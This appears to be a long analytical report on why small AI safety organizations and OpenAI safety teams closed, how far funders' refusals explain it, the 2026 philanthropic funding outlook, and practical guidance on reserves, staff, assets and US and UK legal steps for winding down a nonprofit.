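| Global Challenges Project | Its departing leaders and Kairos | A post by Kairos | Workshop dates |
| Superalignment | OpenAI, after both leaders resigned | Press reports and Leike's posts | Research papers, but not computing power |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI | Platformer | Hardly at all |
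| Preparedness | OpenAI | The Financial Times, which OpenAI disputes | Risk evaluations that OpenAI publishes with new models |

Kairos had to explain itself because it needed students to apply. The Forum wants good researchers to send it proposals. OpenAI had no applicants or grantees waiting for an answer about its safety teams, and it could tell its own employees about the changes in an internal memo. Outsiders have an interest in how the company handles catastrophic risks but no formal role in deciding who works on them.

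OpenAI moved the Mission Alignment employees to other teams, while Meridian laid off most of its staff. Absorption is better for employees in this respect, but it also makes a project's end easier to overlook, because people with secure new jobs have less reason to write a postmortem than a founder who has just run out of money.

For Preparedness, the most useful evidence will be the risk evaluations that accompany OpenAI's new models. If these remain as thorough as before, cover dangers that span several subjects and sometimes delay a release, the team's name will not matter much. The Financial Times's account will seem more accurate if the evaluations become shorter or no longer include explanations of their methods. One release would not be enough to judge by, because evaluations already under way in July would have continued under almost any arrangement.

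In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes serious work still under way that year, including a program of safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and an investigation of the Hugging Face attack with the outside evaluator METR. They also wrote that until the week they were fired, staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent safety organizations. This is evidence against the view that the July changes had ended OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk.

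The three worried that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and would weaken outside scrutiny. They acknowledged that various versions of events were circulating and denied being the source of a press leak. Whatever the reason for the firings, an employee unsure of the rules would now have reason to be more careful about talking to METR.

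## How far the stated reasons explain the closures

Almost every organization described above left some account of why it ended. The table below separates the immediate reason, which is the event that forced the ending, from the underlying reasons, which are people's explanations of that event. It omits OpenAI's safety teams because the company itself decided to end them and said little about why.

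| Organization | Immediate reason | Underlying reasons offered | Who offered them | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | Money ran out during a wait for the LTFF | Burnout; poor communication from the funder | Founder | A commenter blamed funding alone |
| Arkose | Money ran out | Fear of putting off senior researchers; a model that might fall below the funding bar | Arkose, partly as a guess | No funder has confirmed either |
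| Center for AI Policy | Money ran out | Funders' bias toward research; hasty hiring; weak lobbying record | Director; former researcher; Open Philanthropy | Which of these mattered most |
| AISafety.com | Its one client chose an in-house project | Better models removed the point of the research | Founder | Nothing in public |
| Coordinal Research | Burnout, then a refused grant | Too many projects for the money; competition from AI companies; little research experience | Founder; Coefficient Giving for the last | Whether outside tools can last |
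| Atlas Fellowship | Leaders chose to stop | Less impact than hoped; no money for expansion; urgency of AI | Co-founder | The evaluation is unpublished |
| Alvea | Executives chose to stop | Too slow a route to impact | Executives | How much money they returned |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Managers stepped back | Better uses of their time; legal friction | Its head | Whether other funders fill the gap |
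| QURI | Founder took another job | Higher expected value elsewhere; little money for computing | Founder | How far funding drove the choice |
| AI Safety Fund (handed over) | Its administrator closed | Fewer projects and scarce nonprofit funding | Meridian Institute | How independent the fund now is |

Most of the underlying reasons come from people who ran the organizations. Only two are a funder's criticisms of an applicant. Coefficient Giving (still Open Philanthropy when it refused the Center) criticized the Center's lobbying record and Mehta's lack of research experience. Both criticisms are public because the rejected founders shared them.

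### What "lack of funding" leaves open

*Arkose is Closing* gives lack of funding as the reason for the closure, and Green-Lowe wrote that the Center had been unable to get money from "traditional donors". Both statements are true, but they don't show whether funders judged the projects correctly. Funders could have rightly turned down a poor project, misjudged a good one, or rightly chosen slightly better projects over a good one.

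A funder's refusal sometimes has little to do with the project. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools offered grants of around $8 million to $10 million and closed to applications in early February 2026. Less than three weeks later, the funder announced that it was winding down the fund behind the request. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them. Some applicants will therefore have missed out because the funder changed its strategy, and they may report only that they could not raise money.

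Refusals from every major funder can be much stronger evidence of a weak project than a single refusal, depending on how independently the funders decided. As an invented example, suppose that half of all projects are good, and that each funder accepts 50 percent of good projects and 10 percent of weak ones. If five funders judge separately, a good project has a 3 percent chance of being refused by all five and a weak one has a 59 percent chance, so a project that all five refuse has only about a 5 percent chance of being good. If four of the funders copy the first, that chance is 36 percent.

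Real funders are somewhere in between. In 2023, LTFF managers said that their fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, and that they hoped to include more grantmakers. Some donors had also backed projects because they felt sure the LTFF would fund them, though the LTFF had already rejected a few of those projects. The eight refusals Green-Lowe listed probably represented fewer than eight independent opinions, though certainly more than one.

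### Evidence that would separate a weak project from a mistaken funder

Written reasons help when they are specific enough to check. Coefficient Giving's remark about research experience could be checked, since anyone could see that Coordinal had published no research made with its own system. An "especially high bar" is much harder to check. Even honest letters may leave out the main reason. A new LTFF manager wrote in 2022 that when the fund seriously considered a project and rejected it, the usual cause was doubt that the applicant suited the work. Most funders would be reluctant to put that in a letter, as would most founders to repeat it in a postmortem.

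An independent evaluation would be better, and none of the four organizations that failed to raise money has published one. Someone could do this inexpensively by taking a closed organization's last application, removing the names, mixing it with applications that won funding in the same year, and asking experienced evaluators with no stake in the result to rank them all. If the evaluators consistently ranked it near the bottom, the funders were probably right, but if the rankings varied widely, the outcome depended on who read it. The evaluators would have to work with imperfect records, though. Arkose, for example, said on Manifund that it had not tracked some information about its calls well.

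Lightcone Commons, the platform that will spend most of the LTFF's remaining money, may produce similar data in its normal work. Each evaluator submits their own ranking, so the organizers could measure how often evaluators disagree. But evaluators can see each other's rankings by default, which will make some of them agree more than they would have alone.

The third kind of evidence is a similar project that later got money. By a team member's account, the startup accelerator Y Combinator rejected the prediction market Manifold before the blogger Scott Alexander's grants program funded it. An LTFF manager has also described worrying about an applicant's history and then learning that another funder had already made the grant. None of the worries came true. People chose to tell both of these stories, and nobody has collected the opposite cases, in which a second funder ignored a warning and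 regretted it.

Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards, provides a partial test of funders' judgment about the Center for AI Policy. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the group $40 million in 2026. That would have covered the Center's budget for 25 years. If Public First Action gets strong laws through Congress, funders probably underrated advocacy in 2025. They could still have been right about the Center's staff, because another group's success would be stronger evidence about advocacy than about the Center's team.

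### What research on founders and survival adds

People tend to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies and found a large average effect of nearly one standard deviation. Founders seem to do the same. In *Dealing with Failure*, Eggers and Song (2015) followed serial founders in the United States and China. Those whose first company failed were more likely to change industries, as one would expect if they blamed the industry. The change tended to hurt their next company.

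Startup postmortems also mix immediate and underlying reasons. The research firm CB Insights went through 111 of them for *The Top 12 Reasons Startups Fail* (2021) and counted every reason given. Running out of cash or failing to raise more came first, at 38 percent, followed by a lack of market need at 35 percent. Only 14 percent mentioned the wrong team, and 5 percent mentioned burnout. The first two reasons often describe one failure, because investors stop funding a product that nobody wants. Few postmortems may mention the wrong team because the teams were good or because people were unwilling to blame colleagues in public.

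The founders in this field only partly fit the self-serving pattern. Mehta blamed ego and poor focus, Elverlin described ordinary business mistakes, and Hepburn admitted to burnout. They were writing for a community that rewards frankness, and some would need its help again, which gave them a reason to go easy on funders. Green-Lowe was much harder on funders, but also described faults in the Center's early hiring. Funders also have a motive for bias, since a grantmaker who refused a project would rather believe it was weak. The most useful account may be that of the Center's former researcher, who changed their mind after hearing from people outside the organization.

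According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new private-sector businesses close within a year and about half within five years. AI Safety Support lasted about three years under its founders, the Center and Arkose about two, and Coordinal about 18 months. Closures this early are common among young organizations and need no special explanation.

The comparison with ordinary businesses is limited. A shop or software company usually has many possible customers, who decide separately and spend their own money. An AI safety nonprofit has a handful of possible funders, who talk to each other, and the people it helps seldom pay. A single funder's opinion can keep a weak nonprofit open for years or close a good one, so survival is a poorer guide to quality than it is among businesses.

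Research on nonprofit income is closer to the subject. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined 40 studies and found that charities with more varied income were slightly healthier financially. But the studies mostly compared types of income, such as donations, fees and investments, rather than numbers of funders. A group with grants from three foundations would count as undiversified, though it is much safer than a group funded by only one. The findings therefore apply better to Ashgro, which had fee income, than to Arkose.

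### Whether funders should explain their refusals

Founders have asked for reasons when they are rejected and for updates on pending applications. The arguments for and against giving reasons are fairly balanced, but those about updates mostly favor the founders.

*Grantmakers should give more feedback* describes applicants who had been turned down several times without explanation and felt frustrated and "somewhat disrespected". It argues that funders should count this harm to the wider movement when deciding how to use their time. Another critic suggested that a large fund hire one person just to pass on constructive comments, since its reviewers had already done the hard thinking.

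A former interviewer at the recruiting company TripleByte added that applicants who get no feedback invent a theory of why they failed, often a cynical one. Feedback therefore only has to be better than that theory. Arkose's guess about senior researchers was a theory formed in this way, without feedback.

Funders mostly say they don't have time to explain rejections. Coefficient Giving wrote in its call for forecasting proposals that it would not usually give feedback on rejections, because it wanted to concentrate on the most promising proposals and reply quickly to everyone. The FTX Future Fund rejected more than 1,600 applicants after its 2022 open call. At 15 minutes each, feedback would have taken 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. That seems affordable for a fund that planned to give away at least $100 million in a year, but its staff thought they would have to supervise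 whoever wrote the feedback.

LTFF managers also doubted that feedback did much good. The manager who wrote about applicants' fit thought improving a plan usually took several conversations, and even then a rejected project rarely became an excellent one. Applicants might also follow a funder's quick opinion too closely because the funder had money. Another manager once wrote elaborate comments for an applicant, was talked out of sending them, and later decided that not sending them was probably right. That manager gave higher priority to faster decisions and more careful evaluation.

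The Future Fund's staff also feared that one badly worded sentence among thousands of letters could lead to a row on Twitter or a legal threat. The former TripleByte interviewer thought such fears "much overblown", since the company had sent feedback to every candidate without trouble. Its interviewers spent about 30 seconds ticking boxes that added prewritten advice to an email. This would work well for common faults such as an unclear budget, but badly for doubts about a founder's character or competence, where no standard advice exists.

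An LTFF manager explained that some rejections depend on confidential information or reports of misconduct, and that publishing them could hurt applicants and discourage others from applying. This is a good argument against public explanations but a weaker one against private letters. Funders preferred to share information privately among themselves. One critic objected that this could spread one person's subjective judgment among funders who should decide independently. The manager replied that funders should share outside experts' opinions and well-founded concerns about character, but not the mere fact that a proposal fell below one fund's bar.

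A final worry is that applicants who know the reasons will write what funders want to read. Habryka's announcement of Lightcone Commons describes grant evaluation as often adversarial because applicants have an incentive to oversell. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an experienced evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund credits that fund with shutting out people who try to game its process. But a founder can polish a proposal much more easily than a track record, so telling Mehta that Coordinal needed published research would have done little to help Mehta fake it.

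Scientific funders have long sent applicants reviewers' comments so that they can revise and resubmit, but even there the benefit is uncertain. *Is grant review feedback perceived as fair or useful?* (2021) reported on a survey by the American Institute of Biological Sciences and Washington State University of more than 13,000 scientists about their recent applications. It noted that little was known about whether such comments achieve their purpose.

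Funders could give applicants some explanation without writing each one a full letter. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* proposes that funders score each application on a few possible faults and publish the totals, for example that 30 percent were outside the funder's aims. This would help future applicants without embarrassing anyone, but Arkose would have learned which category it fell into only if the funder had also told it privately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already goes further by asking its evaluators to give some positive or negative feedback to the organizations they assess, according to a comment on Habryka's announcement.

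None of the funders' arguments applies strongly to updates on pending applications, which are mainly what Hepburn asked for in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. A funder can send such updates without judging the applicant, revealing confidential information or helping anyone game the process. Coefficient Giving did so in February 2026, when it wrote to all its forecasting applicants about the change in its plans.

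### Why small organizations still close in 2026

Small AI safety organizations are closing while people in philanthropy prepare for more money than they know how to spend. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* compares this to funding 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, the charity evaluator. *Find funding fast*, an advertisement for a founders' program, says "vast torrents" of money from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation are already available. But after Coordinal was turned down that spring, Mehta was pessimistic about starting any organization in the current funding conditions.

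#### Money that donors cannot yet spend

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Canelakes valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching of those pledges at about $144 billion in total on 23 November. That was down from $156 billion four days earlier because the share price had fallen. Very little of this money can reach a nonprofit soon.

| Source | Earliest likely date | Further obstacle |
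|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledged shares and the company match | Spring 2027 for most shares | Donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying out |
| Cofounders' pledge of 80 percent of their equity | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding, and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No timetable | Governance still to be announced |

An organization with Arkose's costs of $25,000 a month would need roughly $135,000 to last from early December 2026 until mid-May 2027, the latest the main restriction on employees' shares can end. It would then have to wait for donors to choose where to give. Some employees may give sooner. The head of Daffy, a donor-advised fund that works with Anthropic, told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now", in a story AsiaOne ran as *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

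Much of the money will also go to other causes. Anthropic's first gifts from a $50 million commitment to Bay Area nonprofits went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar groups. Coefficient Giving, which many expect to handle a large share of the new donations, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had "basically no idea" how much would come, because the donors are individuals. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, so a fall in their shares could shrink the budgets of the groups that examine them.

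The delay explains why the expected windfall has not rescued any of the organizations, but not the refusals of 2025 and early 2026, when existing funders were already spending much more. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than half, and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, compared with an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. That money came after Arkose and the Center, both former grantees, had run out of funds.

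#### Too few people to evaluate projects

Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". For the first round of Lightcone Commons, for example, Habryka had seven confirmed evaluators and expected each to need at least 60 hours to get started and rank projects, or 420 hours in total. With 1,000 applications, that is about 25 minutes for each. The time is still short even though staff screen the applications first, evaluators have AI tools and can ignore subjects they don't know, and many will work longer than the minimum.

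In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the largest obstacle to spending billions well. The cases mostly support this doubt. According to its founder, AI Safety Support was still waiting for a decision in 2023 because the LTFF was low on money. The Center's former researcher knew of no funder that had dismissed the Center without at least a brief evaluation, and Coefficient Giving talked with Mehta for about four months. Still, having more evaluators might have allowed funders to look harder. Grantmakers often deliberately spend little time on borderline projects because they expect them to turn out only slightly above or below the bar. This is efficient for the funder but riskiest for organizations like Arkose, which several funders described as close to the bar.

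#### A preference for research credentials

Mehta thought nonprofit funders favored research credentials and ideas that others already accepted. The funder's rejection of Coordinal fits this complaint, since it cited research experience. But Coefficient Giving's forecasting call encouraged people without traditional academic credentials to apply and counted a successful product as relevant experience. It also set a higher bar for companies and individuals than for nonprofits. If the staff who considered Coordinal used a similar rule, being a Delaware corporation may also have hurt its chances.

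A lack of credentials explains little about the other refusals. Nobody has suggested that Arkose lacked them. The complaint at the Center was that funders preferred to fund research, and its lobbyists had long experience in lobbying by 2025.

#### A funding bar that need not fall

Of the stated reasons, funders' high bar fits the most cases. Arkose, the Center and Coordinal together asked for about $2.8 million for a year. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A funder of that size could have paid for all three but chose not to.

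That choice can be reasonable. One senior grantmaker estimated that the best tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. A funder who believes this will spend its next million on expanding a strong group rather than saving a borderline one. More money lowers the bar for funding only if the number of good proposals grows more slowly than budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluator reported that in 2026 the fund had both more money and "much better funding opportunities", so a project that narrowly missed in 2025 might have missed by more a year later.

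A high bar makes less sense if funders expect the new money to arrive. A dollar should then be worth more in 2026 than in 2028, when donors may be short of good projects, and a dispersed team will be expensive to rebuild. Funders who trust the forecasts should be willing to keep some borderline organizations going for another six or twelve months. The risk that share prices will fall or donors will revoke their pledges is a reason to be stricter.

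## What a graceful wind-down requires

Some AI safety organizations will close even if the new money arrives on time. Wilson's *Searching for Closure* distinguishes deliberate closure, which people carry out on their own timetable, from abrupt closure, when they may have only days to end years of work. The Center for AI Policy's 30-day public appeal left it close to the abrupt kind. Almost every step of a wind-down is easier in a deliberate closure, so an organization should plan for one while it still expects to survive.

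### A closing trigger

A closing trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges the board to vote on whether to close. It can be a cash level, a date by which a grant must arrive, or a result the program has to reach. Boards need one because leaders tend to recognize decline late. Third Bit's *Lessons from Business* (2026), a review of research on company closures, describes a five-stage model of decline in which managers miss the warning signs, then see them but do nothing, then try the wrong remedies, after which the company enters crisis and finally dissolves.

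FutureEverything, a British digital arts organization, announced that it would close in April 2026 unless it secured income to cover 12 months of core costs. It closed on 4 April. Making a closure trigger public gives donors a real deadline, but it also gives staff and partners a reason to start looking elsewhere. A small organization should probably keep its trigger internal until it decides to appeal for money.

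#### How much to hold in reserve

The most useful trigger for winding down a small nonprofit is the amount of cash it needs to close properly. For example, a hypothetical organization has six staff, each costing $9,000 a month, and spends $80,000 a month in total. Everyone gets two months' pay after work stops, and two people stay for three more months to finish the legal and financial tasks.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
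|---|---|---|
| Two months' pay for all staff | 6 × $9,000 × 2 | $108,000 |
| Three more months for two people | 2 × $9,000 × 3 | $54,000 |
| Legal, accounting and contract costs | Estimate | $35,000 |
| Wind-down reserve | | $197,000 |

The reserve equals about two and a half months of normal spending, so the board has to decide before cash falls below $197,000. With $600,000 in the bank, the organization has about five months before it must have new money or start closing, even though its cash would cover seven and a half months of normal spending.

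Waiting longer quickly uses up the money for staff. One month past the trigger, the organization has $117,000, which covers the two months' pay and leaves $9,000 for everything else. After a second month it has $37,000, enough for the lawyers and accountants but almost nothing for staff.

Even $197,000 is a minimum, because it includes no non-payroll costs, which run $26,000 a month, after the last working day. If a lease or software contracts keep half of those costs going for two months, the reserve has to grow by $26,000. If staff need a month after the decision to finish their projects, it has to grow by another $80,000.

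The closure adviser Camille Acey gives a rule of thumb of six to nine months' operating capital (interview in Acey and Schneider, 2025). For the invented organization, that would be $480,000 to $720,000. The larger figure makes sense for a group that has to keep services going while it finds other organizations to take them over. The Full Frame Initiative, an American nonprofit that worked on well-being in social services, had $1.6 million when it chose to close, or about six months' spending on its $3 million budget. It then raised just over $1 million more for the wind-down, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025).

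Only money that the organization can freely spend counts toward the reserve. A grant for a particular research project usually can't pay for severance, and a promised grant may never arrive. Knowledge Futures, a nonprofit that makes publishing software for academic communities, hired staff relying on a three-year commitment from one funder. The nonprofit's *Not Enough* (2025) recounts how the funder negotiated for five months over the second half of the money, set new milestones, and refused to pay after they had been met. Without emergency money from an earlier funder, the organization would have had to shut down sooner.

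Funders could also hold a shared reserve for all organizations. If 50 organizations each kept $197,000, nearly $10 million would sit idle, but if five closed in a typical year, a shared fund would need only about $1 million annually. A group of New York funders that has long supported nonprofit mergers began committing money to wind-downs in 2025. But a funder who has lost confidence in a project may not want to pay to close it, so the original grant should include a promise to cover closing costs.

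#### Too early or too late

People who closed something years ago usually tell Acey, "It went on too long," and never that they should have kept going. This is weak evidence for closing early, because they never saw what another six months would have brought. The group also excludes leaders who kept going and succeeded, and fewer than half of the people who contact Acey close.

Closing too early ends work that might have found a funder, and a team is hard to reassemble. *Spending out*, Hollis's account of closing a British trust with a fixed lifespan, describes deciding when to begin winding down as one of the biggest challenges, since starting early feels premature and starting late risks missing critical steps. The trust considered raising money to extend its life, but its board kept to the plan.

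Based on its figures, the invented organization's board could reasonably compromise by waiting for a named funder's decision on a known date, if it will still have $197,000 on that date. Waiting for the general funding climate to improve is much riskier, because there is no date on which the board would learn that it was wrong. Empowering Endings' *Supporting Better Endings and Transitions in Scotland’s Voluntary Sector* (2025), a draft guide for advisers, suggests asking leaders what amount would fundamentally change the outlook and whether they have any leads of that size. This moves them away from chasing another grant that would fund two more months.

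### The board's decision

Full Frame's leaders compared four possibilities: a sudden collapse if a major donor left, struggling on with fewer staff, a merger, and a planned closure. They looked for a merger partner and found none that fit. One of the three executives had just resigned at a few weeks' notice. In October 2024 the board voted to dissolve the organization, and it closed the following June.

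A board should first find out whether the organization can pay everything it owes. According to the Scottish guide, an organization may be insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due, or if its debts exceed its assets. In either case the board has less freedom. *What to do if your unincorporated association or trust is insolvent*, guidance for charities in England and Wales, makes paying creditors the main responsibility, even if some or all of the charity's activities have to stop. A board in this position should take professional advice before promising severance or giving anything away.

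If the organization is solvent, the board can set a closing date, approve a budget and name someone to manage the closure. It should record its reasons in the minutes, since regulators may ask for them. Many small AI safety groups have a salaried founder on the board. A director with no job at stake is better placed to lead the board's discussion of closing.

### Telling staff first

Staff should hear the decision directly, before the public does and preferably on the day of the vote, because they have the most to lose and need time to find work. Rumors also do damage. Third Bit cites research on financially distressed companies, where legal fees and forced sales cost much less than departing employees, lost customers and distracted managers. It argues that for a small project, the silence between a rumor and an announcement does more harm than an honest announcement would have.

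Funders, grantees and close partners can hear next, then everyone else. The Scottish guide doesn't recommend a fixed order, but it recommends writing down who already knows what. Staff and grantmakers in this small field share offices and friends, so the public notice should follow the first conversation within days rather than weeks.

If staff get early notice, the people needed for the last tasks may leave before those tasks are done. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed 80,000 Hours, EA Funds and other projects, could not find a suitable new chief executive for its American half while shutting down. The job required unusual knowledge of the organization and offered no security. The $54,000 in the reserve example is meant to keep two people until the end, and it will work better if they have the offer in writing.

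The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that gave away its whole endowment, did much more for its staff. *Supporting Atlantic’s Staff in its Final Phase* describes fellowships in which departing employees worked for another organization for up to 12 months at Atlantic's expense. Atlantic funded 49 fellowships for $6.7 million, or about $137,000 each. Employees had to discuss a possible host with their manager before approaching it, so that grantees would not feel pressured to take them. Only a handful of fellowships ended early.

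A six-person nonprofit can't afford this, but its funder might be able to. Coefficient Giving or a similar foundation could pay for three months of a researcher's time at another group for less than it costs to recruit and train a replacement. Any organization can follow Atlantic's cheaper recommendations, which are to give as much notice as possible, be open about plans and communicate often.

Some organizations have to choose between keeping their staff and serving their users. Knowledge Futures laid off many employees immediately to afford keeping its older product running for another 18 months. A larger reserve would have made that choice less severe.

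### Commitments to grantees and users

Knowledge Futures announced in June 2025 that it would support PubPub Legacy, its free site builder for academic publishing, until 31 December 2026. It promised to finish tools for exporting content, create a long-term archive and refund customers who had signed contracts to move to its newer product. According to Knowledge Futures' *PubPub Legacy*, archived sites would stay readable but not editable, and administrators could still export data after the end date.

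The long notice also left time to improve the plan. Knowledge Futures at first advised users against running the software on their own servers because it depended on too many outside services. By January 2026, *A Path Forward for PubPub* reported that a rebuild had made self-hosting much simpler. The rebuild also dropped the record of every keystroke, which was expensive to store and which fewer than 0.1 percent of users needed.

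Most AI safety organizations have simpler promises to keep. A course should finish teaching the students it has admitted, and a fellowship should pay the stipends it has awarded. A grantmaker can make a last round of grants or, like the Long-Term Future Fund, divide its balance between existing applicants and a successor. Catalyst, a British community interest company that supported work on technology and social justice, funded ten projects in a final round of small grants before it closed in March 2026.

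Once an organization has decided to close, it should stop taking donations unless it says clearly that the money will pay for the closure. It should also stop admitting people to programs it may not be able to finish.

### Debts and the costs of closing

The British guidance *How to close a charity* tells trustees to pay or settle the charity's debts before dealing with its remaining funds. These debts may include wages, unused leave, rent, computing bills and penalties for ending contracts early. *Organising your finances for closure*, from NCVO, a membership body for English charities, adds two further steps, a final audit and the destruction of data.

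An organization should write to creditors early. In most legal systems, creditors have a set period to claim what they are owed, and the organization cannot safely give away its remaining assets until that period ends. It should also keep some cash for later bills, because the last tax return may be due months after the last employee leaves. For each unspent grant, it should check whether the agreement requires it to return the money. If the agreement doesn't cover this, the simplest course is to ask the funder.

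### Legal steps for a US 501(c)(3)

A 501(c)(3) has to satisfy both the state that created it and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. State procedures differ. California Attorney General's *Dissolution* sets out the main steps for a public benefit corporation, the usual form for a charity there:

1. The board, the members or both approve the dissolution by majority vote. The plan should list the debts, the remaining assets and who will receive them.
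2. The corporation files a certificate of this decision with the Secretary of State and sends a copy to the Attorney General's charity registry.
3. It asks the Attorney General for a letter waiving objections to the distribution of its assets. The request names each recipient and amount and explains how the recipient's purposes resemble its own. It includes three years of accounts and tax returns, the founding documents and the minutes of the vote.
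4. It pays its debts and distributes what remains.
5. It sends the waiver letter and a certificate of dissolution to the Secretary of State, who will not accept the certificate without the letter.
6. It files a final federal return.

A charity with no money left still needs the letter and has to explain how it used its former assets. A charity that gave away nearly everything without notifying the Attorney General has to explain that too, so it is better to ask first. California has also been writing these procedures into regulations. The California Attorney General's *Dissolution of Charitable Entities* (2024) invited comments on a revised draft until October 2025, so a charity about to close should check the current version.

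#### Where the assets may go

A charity's assets are restricted from the time it is founded. According to the IRS's *Charity*, a page on founding documents, a 501(c)(3) must permanently dedicate its assets to exempt purposes, and when it dissolves, they must go to such a purpose or to a government for public use. If the founding document names a recipient, that recipient must be a 501(c)(3) when it receives the assets, according to the IRS's *Organizational test*.

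An AI safety charity can't divide its last $50,000 among its founders or give it to their next startup. It can sell an asset to a company at a fair price, as Ought did when it sold its intellectual property to Elicit, and the money stays with the charity. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201451034* (2014) concerns a charity that ran bingo games for older people and lost its exemption after giving 72 percent of its remaining assets to recipients that were not 501(c)(3)s.

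#### The final return

A charity must file its final IRS return by the 15th day of the fifth month after it terminates, so one that terminates on 31 August must file by 15 January. A charity that files Form 990 or the shorter 990-EZ marks the return as final and completes Schedule N, which lists the assets, their value, the date of each transfer and the recipients. It also attaches certified copies of its articles of dissolution and dissolution plan. The smallest organizations, generally those with gross receipts of $50,000 or less, report the termination on an electronic postcard.

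A closing organization must also state on Schedule N whether any of its directors, officers or key employees will be involved in an organization that receives its assets. This will often be true in AI safety, where a founder may move to the group that adopts the program. The form requires an explanation but doesn't forbid the transfer.

A charity that completes the federal steps of closing can still lose its tax exemption if it skips the state steps. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202405011* (2024) describes a charity that filed a final return and gave its remaining assets to another 501(c)(3), but relied on an administrative dissolution by the state and declined to file formal articles of dissolution. The IRS decided that the corporation still existed, was no longer doing anything charitable, and should lose its exemption.

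### Other legal forms

| Form | Who receives what remains after debts | Main difference in procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) | Recipients allowed by its charter and state law, but not insiders | A final federal return, without the 501(c)(3) rule on assets |
| Company with investors | Investors and other shareholders, in the order their contracts set | Shareholders usually vote, and the company files a final corporate tax return |
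| Fiscally sponsored project | The sponsor keeps the money for the same purpose or passes it to another charity | The project has no entity to dissolve, so the sponsor ends its contracts and accounts |
| UK charity | Recipients allowed by its governing document, usually for similar purposes | The charity reports to its regulator, and some forms need a members' vote |

A 501(c)(4) may still have duties under state charity law. California requires every public benefit corporation that dissolves to obtain a letter from the Attorney General, whether or not it ever had a tax exemption. An advocacy group that raised money for a narrow charitable purpose should assume that the restriction on that money still applies after the group closes.

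Charities and companies differ most in who can receive their leftover money when they close. The IRS's *PMTA 2024-02* (2024), a legal memorandum, explains that an organization cannot qualify as a 501(c)(3) if its charter or state law would give its assets to members or shareholders. A company can give its assets to shareholders, and Alvea returned its remaining money to investors. Founders who want a company's leftover funds to go to AI safety should therefore write that into its investment agreements at the start.

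A sponsored project's contract with its sponsor determines most of what happens in a wind-down, including who keeps the name and whether the project can move. In Acey and Schneider's interview, Acey praises the nonprofit Educopia, which usually finds another steward for the sponsored projects it closes.

In England and Wales, the procedure depends on the charity's structure. Members of a charitable incorporated organisation can close it with 75 percent of the votes at a meeting. Its trustees then apply to the regulator to dissolve it, declaring that they have settled or provided for all debts. They must notify employees and members within a week of applying, by hand or post rather than email, and the regulator normally removes the charity from the register after three months. A charitable company's first step is to apply to leave the companies register. It must empty its bank accounts before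 applying, because anything it still owns when it dissolves passes to the Crown.

### Dormancy or dissolution

A dormant organization keeps its name, contracts and tax status, which can be useful if somebody wants to restart it. The Center for AI Policy, for example, had a pending application for a 501(c)(3) partner, and a new group would have had to file its own.

A dormant American nonprofit still has to file a return or notice each year, and it automatically loses its tax exemption after three missed years. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202625026* (2026) describes a charity that had stopped filing. When the IRS tried to audit it, letters were returned and the phones were disconnected. A former treasurer thought the charity had already dissolved. The IRS revoked its exemption, so donations were no longer deductible and the charity might owe corporate tax.

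These letters do not set precedents, but they suggest that a 501(c)(3) with no activity is in a weak position even if someone keeps filing its forms. QURI's case is easier to defend because it still maintains tools that people use, and the Atlas Fellowship still had scholarships to pay.

Dissolution is usually better than dormancy when no particular task or likely donor remains. If a board prefers dormancy, it should name one person to receive mail and file returns, set aside money for this, and choose a date, perhaps a year away, on which the organization will dissolve unless it has restarted. Acey also recommends a shorter operational pause for leaders who need time to think. A pause can also continue indefinitely if nobody decides when it ends.

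### Passing on programs

A program is easier to hand over as separate parts. Third Bit recommends an itemized list of what the new host will and will not receive, because a website, a mailing list archive and a promise to protect members' data are different things. The list should also cover the name, the code and any debts. Copyright does not transfer automatically when an organization dissolves, so someone with authority has to sign it over or publish the work under an open license.

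Catalyst publicly sought new stewards for its assets. *Stewarding Catalyst's Legacy* (Hale, 2025) listed seven, including a directory of funders, a forum for funders, a collection of evidence about harm from technology, and an internal handbook. Anyone interested had 11 days to reply, and Catalyst had not yet settled the budget for supporting them. It still found new stewards for the directory, the forum and the evidence collection before it closed less than five months later, and it kept its website as an archive.

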